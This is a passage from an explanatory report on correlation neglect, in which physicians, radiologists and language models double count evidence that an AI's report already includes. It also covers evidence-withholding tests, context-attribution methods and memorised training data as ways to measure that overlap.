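The physicians might have had a good reason to count the dipstick again, such as thinking they could read it better than the AI. Fewer than 30% agreed that they could, and the results stayed the same when Huang and colleagues left those physicians out. The physicians might also have ignored the AI and relied on the dipstick alone. About a third of those who saw the AI's predictions in the first part did largely ignore them, but leaving out the physicians who had ignored their results in that part did not change the finding either.

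The survey has several limits. The patients were invented, and the physicians used the AI for only a few cases and never learned whether they had been right. The AI gave a positive or negative answer rather than a probability. The two results always agreed, so the physicians never faced a problem like the art dealer's, in which the AI's answer is bad news even though the AI was given favourable evidence.

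### Radiologists and an AI that read the same X-ray

The Danish physicians knew exactly which item the AI had used. A radiologist and an AI that examine the same X-ray also share evidence, but nobody can list which features each of them noticed. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied 227 professional radiologists who gave probabilities for abnormalities in chest X-rays from 324 past patients. An AI trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays also gave a probability for each abnormality. The radiologists knew that the AI used only the X-ray, and they studied 50 examples of its output before they began.

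The radiologists saw each X-ray alone, with the AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history, which contained the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, was private evidence that the AI lacked. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy against the averaged judgment of five experienced chest specialists.

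By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists could see the AI's probabilities, the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18%, but their accuracy did not improve on average. The clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%.

The average combines two opposite effects. Seeing the AI's probability made the radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, but less accurate when the probability was in the middle of the range. Someone who combined the evidence correctly would do at least as well, on average, with any AI probability as without it, so the radiologists must have combined the evidence incorrectly.

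Agarwal and colleagues considered whether radiologists might give the AI's evidence too little weight or treat it as independent of their own reading. These errors have different effects. Suppose that 10% of patients have an abnormality. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the probability at 50%, and the AI, which has analysed the same shadow, reports 30%. If the AI usually reports more than 30% when a shadow looks like this to her, its report is a reason for her to go below 50%.

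A radiologist who only underweights the AI will lower her estimate, but not far enough. A radiologist who treats the AI as independent will make the art dealer's mistake. She will compare its 30% with the prior of 10% and raise her estimate, to 79% if she gives the AI full weight. Neglecting the overlap can therefore move a verifier in the wrong direction, which underweighting alone never does.

To tell the errors apart, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a formula for the radiologist's log-odds after seeing the AI:

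b × (weight of the AI's evidence) + d × (radiologist's own log-odds)

A radiologist who combines the AI's evidence with her own correctly has b and d both equal to 1. One who underweights the AI relative to her own reading has a b smaller than her d. The overlap affects the first bracket, because the weight of the AI's evidence depends on what the radiologist compares the AI's probability with. If she neglects the overlap, she compares it with the base rate of the abnormality, and if she allows for the overlap, she compares it with what she already knows from the X-ray.

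The second version of the formula is hard to calculate because nobody can observe what a radiologist sees in an X-ray, so Agarwal and colleagues used the radiologists' stated probabilities. Some radiologists assessed the same patients with and without the AI, in most cases at least two weeks apart. A machine-learning program used the assessments without the AI to estimate how often an abnormality was present for each combination of the radiologist's probabilities and the AI's. The difference in log-odds between this estimate and the radiologist's own probability is what the AI's report should have added. The researchers then checked which version of the formula best predicted the radiologists' answers with the AI.

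| Assumption about the radiologists | Weight on the AI (b) | Weight on own reading (d) | Misfit (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| They treat the AI as independent | 0.26 | 0.88 | 3.3 |
| They allow for overlap on the abnormality in question | 0.25 | 1.00 | 32.2 |
| They allow for overlap across all abnormalities | 0.53 | 1.02 | 29.3 |

The first version fits far better, and statistical tests reject the other two in its favour. It implies that the radiologists made both errors, neglecting the overlap and giving the AI about a quarter of the weight they should have given an independent source. With these weights, the radiologist in the example goes from 50% to 59% instead of 79%. Her distrust limits the damage from double counting, as it can in the theory, but she still moves in the wrong direction.

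Agarwal and colleagues also examined cases in which the two ways of reading the AI's probability pointed in opposite directions. In these cases, seeing the AI's probability increased the radiologists' average error by 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1. Combining it correctly with their own evidence would have reduced the error by 0.085. A version of the formula that includes only underweighting cannot explain why the radiologists got worse.

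The formula describes an average, but the radiologists varied, and 48% of them became more accurate with the AI. The researchers did not preregister this part of the analysis, and it assumes that a radiologist's stated probabilities capture everything she and the AI both took from the X-ray. Unlike Huang and colleagues, they also did not vary the overlap at random. But their radiologists read real X-rays and saw an AI that often disagreed with them. Both experiments suggest that people neglect the overlap, and this agreement is stronger evidence because the experiments have different weaknesses.

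### Why people notice the overlap but do not discount for it

Economists and psychologists studied this error before AI advice became common. Enke and Zimmermann's *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019) is the usual reference in economics. It concerns normally distributed signals. Agarwal and colleagues note that people react too strongly to such signals when they ignore a positive correlation between them.

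Strittmatter, Pilditch and Lagnado (2024), in *Reasoning about (In)Dependent Evidence*, found evidence against the simplest explanation, which is that people fail to notice the overlap. They gave 80 people a medical story and a criminal one. In the medical story, a patient has a 10% chance of a tumour. Two doctors, a novice who is right 80% of the time and a senior who is right 95% of the time, examine her in turn and both diagnose a tumour. In one of the two stories, the second expert had read the first expert's report before reaching a conclusion, while in the other the second expert knew nothing about it.

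The participants understood that the second report depended more on the first when the second expert had read it, rating the dependence at 46 on average on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 11 otherwise. But their final probabilities were almost the same, at 84% and 87% respectively, and the difference was not statistically significant.

For independent reports, the right answer is 89%, because likelihood ratios of 4 and 19 turn odds of 1 to 9 into 8.4 to 1. The participants came close to that. When the second doctor has read the first report, the right answer depends on how much the second doctor relied on it, which the story left open. If the second doctor simply repeated the first diagnosis, the probability should stay at 68% when the first doctor was a senior and 31% when the first doctor was a novice. So 84% is right only if the first report hardly influenced the second doctor, which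 the participants did not believe.

Participants who saw more dependence tended to raise their probabilities less after the second report, but perceived dependence explained only about 4% of the variation in these increases. With 80 participants, the study could also have missed a modest discount.

Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2019), in *Shared Evidence*, tested a case that is easier to calculate. They asked 196 people to judge whether a patient had a disease, starting from a probability of 50%. A marker was present in 90% of cell samples from people with the disease and 10% of samples from people without it. Technicians who were right 80% of the time reported whether the patient's cells contained the marker. For some participants, the first two technicians examined the same sample, and for others they examined different samples.

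The participants' estimates did not depend on whether the technicians examined the same sample or different ones. This mistake was small, since the correct probability after two positive reports is 89% with different samples and 85% with the same one. Ignoring the overlap would cause a much larger error if the technicians hardly ever made mistakes, because a second report on the same sample would then add almost nothing.

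Pilditch and colleagues also asked which sample the second technician should examine. A different sample is always more informative in this set-up, and 51% of participants chose it, but 36% preferred a second report on the same sample. Some people apparently want evidence confirmed even when they would learn more from other evidence. Similarly, more than 75% of the Danish physicians considered it important to see the dipstick result separately, although the AI had already used it.

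People sometimes take dependence into account. Strittmatter and colleagues describe an earlier experiment about the cause of a plane crash, in which participants gave more weight to two investigators who had worked separately than to two who had not. This difference largely disappeared when one investigator was more reliable than the other. Tracking both reliability and dependence may be too hard for most people.

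Another possible explanation is the kind of judgment people are asked to make. Strittmatter and colleagues cite Schum and Martin (1982), who found that people double count redundant evidence when they give a single overall judgment but are more sensitive to redundancy when they judge each item separately. Asking people about dependence directs their attention to one link between two reports. To estimate the probability of a tumour, they must turn that link into a number, and they may not know how.

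The first part of the Danish survey suggests that the missing step may be a learned rule. A negative result there was stronger evidence than a positive one, because it divided the odds of infection by 3, while a positive result only doubled them. The physicians allowed for this difference with the dipstick but not with the AI, although both had the same stated accuracy. Huang and colleagues attribute this to medical training, which teaches that a negative dipstick of this kind is good at ruling out infection. The physicians had no familiar rule for the AI's results and probably none for overlapping results either, so they may not have known what to do when reminded that the AI had used the dipstick.

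### Language models that know which reports share a source

The verifier can also be a language model, such as one that reads several documents and judges how likely a claim is. Shao and colleagues gave such models problems with exact answers to test whether they count evidence correctly. Each problem had a hidden yes-or-no fact with a stated prior of 25%, 50% or 75%. Two sources each supplied three reports about the fact, and each report had a 65% chance of being right.

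The three reports from one source had independent errors in some problems and always matched in others. In the rest, their correctness had a correlation of 0.3 or 0.6. The prompt stated all of this, including which reports came from which source, so the model had everything it needed to calculate the right probability. There were 2,976 problems, 744 at each of the four levels of correlation.

Suppose the prior is 50% and all six reports say yes. If their errors are independent, the right answer is 98%. If the three reports from each source always match, there are only two pieces of evidence, and the right answer is 78%.

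Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.1 percentage points of the right probability in all but three of their nearly 6,000 answers, and did not double count at any level. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, did double count. When the reports from a source always matched, it gave three reports 2.9 times the weight of one. In the example, that would produce 97% instead of 78%, almost the same as naive combination. Two open-weight models gave three matching reports even more weight, 3.4 times that of one report for Qwen2.5-32B and 5.5 times for Gemma 3 27B. GPT-6 Luna usually gave the reports too little weight, because it repeated the prior in about half of its answers.

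Shao and colleagues then added a remedy that people often suggest for double counting, telling the model to use only the earliest report from each source and count it once. This is correct if the reports from a source always match, but otherwise it discards evidence. In the example with independent errors, it lowers the answer from 98% to 78%.

Opus and Sol followed the instruction in every problem, which made their probabilities less accurate whenever the reports were not exact copies. Shao and colleagues measured this error as the average squared distance between the model's probability and the correct one. When the reports' errors were independent, it rose from almost zero to 0.044. Even a perfect reasoner would have had a Brier score of 0.133 on these problems, because the evidence leaves the answer uncertain. The instruction therefore made the models' predictions about a third worse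 by that measure. When the reports were copies, the instruction made no difference, because both models had already counted them only once.

The instruction raised Haiku's squared distance from the right answers by 0.030 when errors were independent, and lowered it by the same amount when the reports were copies. It began to help somewhere between correlations of 0.3 and 0.6. Luna rarely followed the instruction, but its answers still moved closer to the right ones, by 0.014, when errors were independent.

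So the instruction helps a model that overcounts, provided that the reports overlap heavily, and harms a model that already counts correctly. Following the instruction well doesn't mean a model benefits from it, since the two models that followed it perfectly lost the most. Shao and colleagues also tried a gentler note, which explained that copies add nothing, that other reports from the same source may add something, and that the model should avoid both overcounting and undercounting. This note did almost no harm to any of the four main models, but it helped them only slightly.

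Opus and Sol, which succeeded, reasoned before they answered, whereas Haiku and Luna ran with the reasoning feature turned off. In an additional test, the researchers told the models not to write out any reasoning, and the share of Haiku's answers that were exactly right fell from 38% to 8%. Avoiding double counting may therefore depend as much on whether a model can work through the calculation as on which model is used.

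The other condition is that the prompt gave the exact degree of dependence. In another test, Shao and colleagues withheld those numbers and described the dependence only in words, at one of four levels. Opus and Sol then matched the exact answer in 32% and 44% of problems, down from 100%. They could not be expected to match it every time without the numbers, and they still gave less weight to more dependent reports. But a verifier outside the laboratory will usually know even less about the dependence.

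Language models can also notice a dependence and then fail to use it, as people did in the tumour study. Shao and colleagues cite research on medical verification by Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), who found that a model that recognizes that studies share a lineage does not necessarily discount them.

*Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* describes a related test with two much smaller models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini. Each prompt contained a series of reports about a yes-or-no question and stated whether each report introduced a new observation or only passed on an earlier one. The prompts also included each source's track record, so the correct probability could again be calculated exactly. The researchers first trained the models in the ordinary way, on prompts paired with the correct probabilities.

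This training did not teach the models to ignore repeated evidence. After eight reports that only passed on old evidence, their natural log-odds had moved by about 1 on average, when they should not have moved at all. That shift would move a probability of 50% to 73% or 27%. When two prompts differed only in whether a report was new or passed on, the difference between a model's two answers was only about 3% of the correct size for Qwen and 7% for Phi.

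The researchers then trained the models on comparisons between prompts. The training penalized a model if its answer changed when a prompt gained only repeated evidence, or if it changed by the wrong amount when a prompt gained new evidence. This cut the drift after eight repetitions by about 90%. The models still reacted to new observations about as accurately as before, so they had not simply become unresponsive. The gap between new and repeated reports also rose to nearly 80% of the correct size. These results are for small models with special training, so we can't use them to estimate how often current commercial models make the same mistake. But they show that stating where evidence came from is not always enough, and that training can teach a model to use that information.

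### A copied report and a mixed report

Most of these laboratory problems repeat the same evidence, as in three copies of a report, so a verifier can keep one copy and ignore the other two. The doctor's problem is different because an AI's report usually mixes the verifier's evidence with something new, and the verifier can't simply ignore either the report or their own evidence.

When the doctor had the test and the symptom, and the AI had the test and the note, their figures of 75% and 67% together supported 86%. The doctor needs the subtraction rule to reach 86%, and she won't get there if she treats the two figures as reports from a common source and keeps only one. Shao and colleagues did not give their models a problem of this kind, so the near-perfect answers from Opus and Sol do not show that a language model would solve it.

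The repeated reports in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* are closer to the doctor's situation in another way. In the long series, each report repeated the model's own previous probability, so the model already had the evidence behind the figure it received. But those figures never contained anything new, and the right response was always to ignore them.

In the Danish survey, the physicians also had a simple solution, which was to update on the AI's prediction and disregard the dipstick. A message on the screen told them that the AI had used the dipstick, and they did not have to work out what else it had used. A verifier who receives only a probability of 67% has a harder task, so the physicians' failure is discouraging for that verifier. The radiologists did face the harder task, since each had noticed some things in the X-ray that the AI had missed, and had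 missed some that the AI had noticed.

A verifier who ran a test personally may trust it more than a stranger's report of the same test, or may be more likely to recognize it in the AI's answer. In the tumour and cell-sample studies, and in both studies of language models, all the evidence came from other people or invented sources. The radiologists gave their own reading more than three times the weight they gave the AI's evidence, but Agarwal and colleagues did not test whether the radiologists would have treated another radiologist's reading the same way.

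## Can overlap be measured by withholding evidence from the AI?

The Danish physicians knew from an on-screen message that the AI had used the dipstick. Without such a message, a verifier who controls what the AI reads can often find out whether it used her evidence by running an evidence-withholding test. She asks for the probability with her evidence in the prompt, asks again without it, and compares the answers.

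### Asking with and without the test result

The procedure has five steps:

1. The verifier lists the case evidence she holds and finds every place where it appears in the AI's prompt.
2. She asks for the probability of the claim with the full prompt.
3. She deletes her evidence, changes nothing else, and asks the same model the same question in a new session.
4. She repeats both questions several times, converts the answers to log-odds and averages each set.
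5. She subtracts the average without the evidence from the average with it.

The difference between the AI's log-odds with and without the verifier's evidence is the weight that evidence had in the report. In the doctor's case, the AI reports 67% with the test result in the file and 18% without it. Withholding the result lowers the log-odds from 3.0 to −6.5 decibans, so the test's weight is 9.5 decibans. The odds fall from 2 to 2/9, a factor of 9, which is the test's likelihood ratio.

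The 18% reflects only the prior and the note in the old records, so naive combination with the doctor's own 50% gives the correct 67%.

The art dealer and the AI have both seen the certificate, and both put the probability that the painting is genuine at 73%. If the dealer deletes the certificate from the prompt, the AI's report falls to 12%, which shows him that the AI's other evidence suggests the painting is not genuine. Combining the 12% with his own 73% gives the correct probability, 27%.

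Differences in percentage points are a poor measure of the weight of evidence, because the same evidence moves a probability less near 0% or 100%. The doctor's test accounts for 49 points of a 67% report, but it would raise a probability of 95% by only 4 points. Rounding also matters more near the ends of the scale. An AI that reports whole percentages may say 99% for anything from 98.5% to 99.5%, and the odds triple across that range.

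### Why the AI needs a fresh session

It would be easier to leave the test result in the prompt and tell the AI to ignore it. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested this approach on two older models, GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B. They used 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, wrote versions with and without the person's race and gender, and compared the models' log-odds of answering "yes".

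When the prompt included race and gender, GPT-4.1's natural log-odds differed by an average of 3.85 from those it gave when it had never seen these details. Telling it to ignore them increased the gap to 4.64, and asking what it would have decided if it had not known them increased it to 9.24. The gap was still 7.25 when the conversation also contained a rewritten scenario without these details and the user asked the model to consider only that version. A new session without these details avoids the problem because the model doesn't have to ignore anything.

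Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, gave GPT-5 a similar instruction on forecasting questions, telling it not to look at the background information and the rules for settling each question. The correlation between its errors and those of human forecasters hardly changed, from 0.963 to 0.967. This is weaker evidence, because surprising outcomes also produce correlated errors, but it gives no sign that the instruction separated the model's evidence from the humans'.

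Asking the AI how much the test mattered is no better. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports that when a language model was asked directly for the log-likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence, its answers were too large and often had the wrong sign. The model did better when asked, in separate calls, how typical the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false.

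The doctor also cannot rely on the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes tests on a forecasting model called EF-8B, in which researchers removed one news article at a time from the prompts for 354 questions. Across 1,303 comparisons, the change in the forecast had a rank correlation of only 0.215 with the change in the written reasoning. An article could therefore affect the forecast without changing the reasoning much.

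### How many times to ask

Language models usually give slightly different answers to the same question, so comparing a single pair of answers can mislead. In *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses* (2023), researchers asked a language model 100 times for the probability of pneumonia in the same patient before any test. The middle half of its answers ran from 69% to 78%, a spread of about 2 decibans.

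If the doctor's AI varied as much and its answers were roughly normally distributed, a single pair of answers, one with the evidence and one without, would measure a weight to within about 4 decibans in 95% of cases. That is enough to detect her test, which weighs 9.5 decibans, but not the note, which weighs 3.0. Averaging three answers to each prompt, as the researchers did for EF-8B, would narrow the margin to about 2.4 decibans, and averaging ten would narrow it to about 1.3.

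Deleting an item also shortens the prompt and moves the remaining text, which may affect the answer. A placebo can show how much. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu (2026) added made-up news articles to the material that forecasting models read. Lu also added neutral articles and counted only the change in forecasts beyond what those had caused. Similarly, the doctor could replace the test result with an irrelevant entry of similar length and check that deleting that entry leaves the AI's report unchanged.

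### Whose reading of the test should stand?

The withholding test measures how much weight the model gives the evidence. The verifier may weigh it differently. Suppose the doctor gives the positive result a likelihood ratio of 4, because she has seen many false positives at her clinic, while the model gives it 9. The AI still reports 67% with the test and 18% without it. The doctor can now avoid double counting in two ways:

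- She removes the model's weight, dividing the AI's odds of 2 by 9, and then multiplies by her own ratio of 4. The odds are 8 to 9, or 47%.
- She removes her own weight, dividing the AI's odds by 4, and then multiplies by 4 again. The odds are back at 2 to 1, or 67%.

Both calculations count the test once, but they weigh it differently. Replacing the model's weight with her own gives 47%. Keeping the model's weight gives 67%, whatever ratio she believes in. The right answer depends on whose weight is correct. In the terms of the philosophers who study deference, she should choose 67% if she trusts the AI to judge evidence, and 47% if she trusts it only to find things in the file.

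Such disagreements can be large. In the pneumonia case, the language model's median probability was 72% before the test, 95% after a positive result and 25% after a negative one, so a positive result multiplied its odds by about 7.4 and a negative one divided them by about 7.7. The reference ranges in *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses* imply factors of only about 2.6 and 3. The median clinician also overweighted the test, but by less, with factors of about 4.8 and 4. A doctor who used the reference factors to remove the test's influence from the model's report would remove only part of it.

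The measured weight may also depend on the model's other beliefs. According to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), new evidence can change the strength of a model's existing preference as well as add support for an answer. Suppose the test result adds 9.5 decibans but also shrinks the AI's earlier log-odds by a fifth. The log-odds would go from −6.5 to 4.3 decibans, and withholding the result would show a likelihood ratio of about 12 instead of 9. The AI's answer without the result is still 18%, so the doctor can use it as before. But the ratio of 12 may not apply to her next patient.

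### Two copies of one result

The most serious failure occurs when the prompt contains the same evidence twice. Suppose a patient's file contains the laboratory's record of a positive test and a nurse's letter that repeats the result. The AI correctly counts them as one test.

| What the AI reads | Report |
|---|---|
| Laboratory entry, letter and note | 67% |
| Letter and note | 67% |
| Laboratory entry and note | 67% |
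| Note | 18% |

If the doctor deletes only the laboratory entry, the AI's report doesn't change, because the letter also contains the test result. She may conclude that the AI ignored her test, multiply its odds of 2 by the test's likelihood ratio of 9, and arrive at 95%. Deleting only the letter would seem to confirm her mistake, because the report wouldn't change then either. She can measure the test's full effect on the report by deleting both.

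Cheng, Geuter and colleagues (2026), in *Jevidence*, found the same weakness in real documents. They studied classifiers, built from language models, that return a probability for each of a fixed set of answers without writing text. Using a method called leave-one-out, they deleted one passage at a time and ranked the passages by how much each deletion lowered the probability of the chosen answer. They then checked whether people had marked the top passage as evidence, and compared the results with those of their own method, which uses the model's internal attention to each passage to predict the effect of deleting it.

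Leave-one-out was nearly as good as their method when deleting a single marked passage moved the probability by at least five points, trailing by 1.2 and 4.6 percentage points on the two models they examined closely. It trailed by 20 to 42 points on the other questions, which included those where the probability moved only after all the marked passages were deleted, those whose answer also appeared elsewhere in the document, and those the model could answer without the document. For this last group, leave-one-out was not necessarily wrong about what had influenced the model, because the marked passages may have had no influence. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) also finds that scoring passages one at a time fails when a prompt contains redundant or overlapping material.

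Some models count copies as separate evidence, as Claude Haiku 5.5 did in the experiments by Shao and colleagues. Such an AI would apply the factor of 9 twice and report 95%. If the doctor deleted one copy, the report would fall to 67%, and she would measure the expected ratio of 9. She might then think the 67% no longer reflected her test. If she deleted both copies, the report would fall to 18%, and she could tell from the total ratio of 81 that the AI itself had counted the test twice.

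The verifier should normally delete all her evidence together, including every copy. This takes only two different prompts, one with her evidence and one without, and she can then combine the AI's answer to the second with her own evidence. She needs to delete items separately only if she wants to know which of them the AI used.

Shapley values are a compromise between single and group deletion. They come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. An item's Shapley value is how much adding it changes the log-odds, averaged over every possible order of adding the items to an empty prompt. Whichever copy of the test is added first contributes 9.5 decibans and the other contributes nothing, so each copy gets about 4.8. The note contributes 3.0 in every order. The three values add up to 12.6 decibans, the whole distance from the prior to the report.

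Both copies now get some credit, but the doctor still has to recognize that they are copies. If she removes only the 4.8 decibans credited to the laboratory entry, she leaves half of the test's weight in the report.

| Method | Different prompts for 10 items | Different prompts for 20 items |
|---|---|---|
| Delete all the verifier's evidence together | 2 | 2 |
| Delete one item at a time | 11 | 21 |
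| Approximate Shapley values | 100 | 200 |
| Exact Shapley values | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |

The approximate figures use a rule of thumb from *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) of ten model calls per document. That approximation assumes the documents are independent, which is unrealistic for documents collected to answer one question. Repeating each prompt ten times to average out the noise multiplies every figure in the table by ten. *llmSHAP* (2025) warns that random variation in a model's answers can also break some of the mathematical guarantees of Shapley values. For example, two identical copies of a document should receive equal values, but they may not if the model generates a new answer each time.

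Evidence that matters only in combination causes the opposite problem. Suppose the AI has read both the dealer's letter, which dates the painting to 1890, and a record that the canvas maker opened in 1895, and the contradiction divides its odds that the painting is genuine by 20. Deleting either document removes the whole effect, so testing them one at a time attributes a factor of 20 to each, or 400 in total. Shapley values would split the factor of 20, which is 13 decibans, equally between the two documents. Deleting the dealer's letter also stops the AI from noticing the contradiction, and the dealer would miss it too if he combined the resulting report with his own evidence. In this case he should start from the full report and add only his private evidence.

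### When the AI can still tell what is missing

Deleting a test result does not always delete the information in it. Suppose the clinic books a specialist appointment for 90% of patients with a positive test and 10% of those with a negative one, whether or not they are ill. If the doctor deletes the result but leaves the appointment in the file, the AI can work out that the test was probably positive, so it reports 50% instead of the 18% it would report if the appointment were deleted too.

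Because the doctor deleted the result but not the appointment, she makes two mistakes. She measures a likelihood ratio of about 2 for her test instead of 9, and she treats the 50% as independent of the test. Combining the 50% with the ratio of 9 gives 90%, but the right answer is still 67%.

Such traces are easy to overlook. Christian and Mazor let each model send a rewritten question to a fresh copy of itself. GPT-4.1's rewrites never stated the person's race or gender, but they kept pronouns that revealed the gender in 33% of cases when the model was told to ignore these details, and in 18% when it was told to estimate what it would answer without knowing them. A prescription, diagnosis code or changed dose in a patient's file could reveal a test result in the same way.

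An AI with a search tool can find the withheld evidence again. If a forecaster deletes the announcement about Grok 4 from the prompt, the AI may still read it in the news or find a market price that reflects it. Turning off the search tool would prevent this, but it would also remove new evidence that the forecaster wants the AI to use. It is better to save the documents from one search, delete the announcement and everything that repeats or reflects it, and give the AI the remaining documents with searching turned off. The version with the announcement should use the same saved documents, since different search results could also make the two reports differ. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* similarly replayed one sequence of evidence for all the methods it compared.

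A model may also have absorbed the evidence during training, in which case deleting it from the prompt cannot remove it.

Sometimes an AI treats the absence of a result as evidence. Suppose doctors usually order this test when a patient looks ill, so a file without a result is half as probable for an ill patient as for a healthy one. An AI that has learned this pattern will count the missing result as evidence against the disease and report 10% instead of 18%. The doctor would measure a likelihood ratio of 18. If she combined the 10% with her own evidence, she would stay at 50%, which is too low.

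She can avoid this by replacing the result with a statement that the patient had the test but the result is unavailable. The AI then knows in both versions that someone ordered the test, so only the result differs.

### Adding the evidence instead

A verifier cannot always delete evidence from the AI's prompt. Hospital software, for example, may assemble the prompt from records that a doctor cannot edit, but still let her type a message. She can then run the test in reverse by adding her evidence and checking whether the AI's report changes. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) makes this kind of comparison with its EvolveCast framework, which judges how well a model updates by comparing its probability forecasts before and after new information with those of a human crowd.

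Suppose the AI reports 67% and the doctor doesn't know whether it has seen her test result. She tells the AI that the test was positive. If the AI had already used the result and recognizes it, the report stays at 67%. If the AI had reached 67% from other evidence, the report should rise to 95%.

Each outcome has other explanations. The report may stay at 67% because the AI ignores her message or doesn't believe it. It may rise to 95% because the AI already had the result and mistakes her message for a second positive test. The wording of the message may matter too. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) examines whether language models respond differently to the same information depending on whether the prompt presents it as something learned or something someone said.

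A model may also already give a claim 100%. As *Hearsay or Fact?* notes, further support cannot then raise the figure, so the lack of change doesn't show whether the new information had any influence.

Giving the AI the opposite result can help. The doctor writes that the test was negative, using a separate session to keep this false information out of the patient's record. An AI that had never seen the test should divide its odds by 9, which lowers its probability from 67% to 18%. An AI that had used the positive result, and takes her message as a correction, should divide its odds by 9 to remove that result and by 9 again to add the negative one, which lowers its probability to 2.4%. A drop that large is good evidence that the report included the positive result. The smaller drop does not show that the AI lacked the result, because an AI that had it but took her message to be about another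 test would also fall to 18%.

### What researchers have measured

Context attribution measures how much each part of a prompt affects a model's output. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used method. It takes a response that a model has already written and repeatedly deletes random sentences from the prompt, giving each sentence an even chance of staying. After each deletion, it calculates how probable the same response would be. It then fits a formula in which each sentence adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of the response. The fitting favours formulas in which most of these amounts are zero, since usually only a few sentences matter.

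Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried between 32 and 256 random deletions per response. In one example with a 98-sentence prompt, 32 deletions were enough, whereas leave-one-out would need 98. Random deletion also handles duplicate evidence better than leave-one-out. Both copies of the doctor's test would be missing from about a quarter of the prompts, so an ordinary linear fit would give each copy about half of the test's weight, as Shapley values do.

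Researchers usually measure accuracy by how well the fitted amounts predict the effect of new random deletions, expressed as a rank correlation from −1 to 1. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) compared ContextCite with three later methods on three open-weight models and three sets of question-answering or summarizing tasks.

| Method | Lowest correlation | Highest correlation |
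|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| AttriBoT | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| TracLLM | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| TokenShapley | 0.11 | 0.56 |

These figures overstate ContextCite's performance because the measure closely resembles the way ContextCite fits its formula, as Trinh and colleagues note. All four methods were also close to chance at telling whether a passage had mattered because it was in the prompt or because the model had already learned its content.

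Other successors need less computation. Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, choose each deletion based on the results so far, and need up to 30% fewer model calls for the same or better quality. Cheng and colleagues' method needs no extra calls once trained, and adds only 2% to 7% to the time a decision takes. Leave-one-out took 33 to 36 times as long, and ContextCite with 128 deletions took 68 to 88 times as long. But Cheng and colleagues' method is trained to find passages relevant to the question, while the doctor needs to know which passages changed the answer, and by how much.

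ContextCite and the three methods that Trinh and colleagues compared with it explain the text a model writes, so their scores cannot simply replace the withholding test. In the doctor's case, ContextCite would measure how deleting a sentence changes the probability that the model writes "67%". If deleting a minor detail made the model write "66%" nearly every time, the probability of "67%" would fall sharply and the detail would get a high score, although the report had barely changed. The subtitle of *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* (2025), "next-word probability is not pre-test probability", makes this distinction for medicine.

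ContextCite also differs from the withholding test in how it handles written reasoning. When it explains one statement in a response, it keeps the model's earlier text unchanged. If the AI had already written that the positive test makes the disease likely, deleting the test from the prompt would leave that sentence in place, and the probability of "67%" might hardly change. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) presents a method that traces influence through the model's own reasoning, which earlier methods miss. The doctor avoids the problem in the withholding test by having the AI reason again from the beginning.

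A few studies do measure effects on probabilities for a claim or an answer. Cheng and colleagues used the probabilities that their classifiers gave to fixed answers. The EF-8B experiment used stated forecasts, but it recorded changes in percentage points and included copies or overlapping articles only by accident, if at all. *Interpretable Probability Estimation with LLMs via Shapley Reconstruction* (2026) uses Shapley values to estimate how much each factor contributes to a language model's probability estimate, then builds a new estimate from those contributions. These researchers wanted to explain or improve a model's output rather than combine it with evidence that someone else held. Before relying on the withholding test, a hospital could try it on invented patients whose correct probabilities it can calculate, including some whose files contain the same result twice.

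## How can overlap be detected when the evidence may be in the training data?

A withholding test changes what the AI reads but leaves the model unchanged. Training adjusts a language model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, to make it better at predicting its training text. The model uses the same parameters to produce every later answer, so deleting a document from the prompt doesn't remove anything the model learned from it during training.

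Suppose the doctor wants to know whether a new drug prevents migraines, and one in ten drugs at this stage works. She has read a published trial whose result is nine times as probable if the drug works as if it doesn't, so her probability is 50%. The AI learned about the trial in training, along with a laboratory study that she hasn't read and that has a likelihood ratio of 2. It reports 67% whether or not she pastes the trial into the prompt. If she concludes that the AI made no use of the trial, she will count the trial twice and reach 95% by naive combination. As with the laboratory entry and the nurse's letter, the AI has two copies of her evidence, and she can delete only the one in the prompt.

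Disguising the question doesn't reliably help either. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, gave GPT-4o the text of an Ethan Allen earnings call after replacing the names, numbers, places and dates with placeholders. The model still identified the company, quarter and year. It also recognized the company in every disguised call from Apple, Meta and Microsoft.

### Did the evidence appear after training ended?

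If the trial came out after the developers finished collecting training data, the model can't have learned about it in training. Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023, to recall economic figures and to date front pages of *The Wall Street Journal* from their headlines. They found that its accuracy dropped sharply for material from after that month.

| Task for GPT-4o | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
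|---|---|---|
| US unemployment rate, average error | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
| US GDP growth, average error | 0.15 points | 0.95 points |
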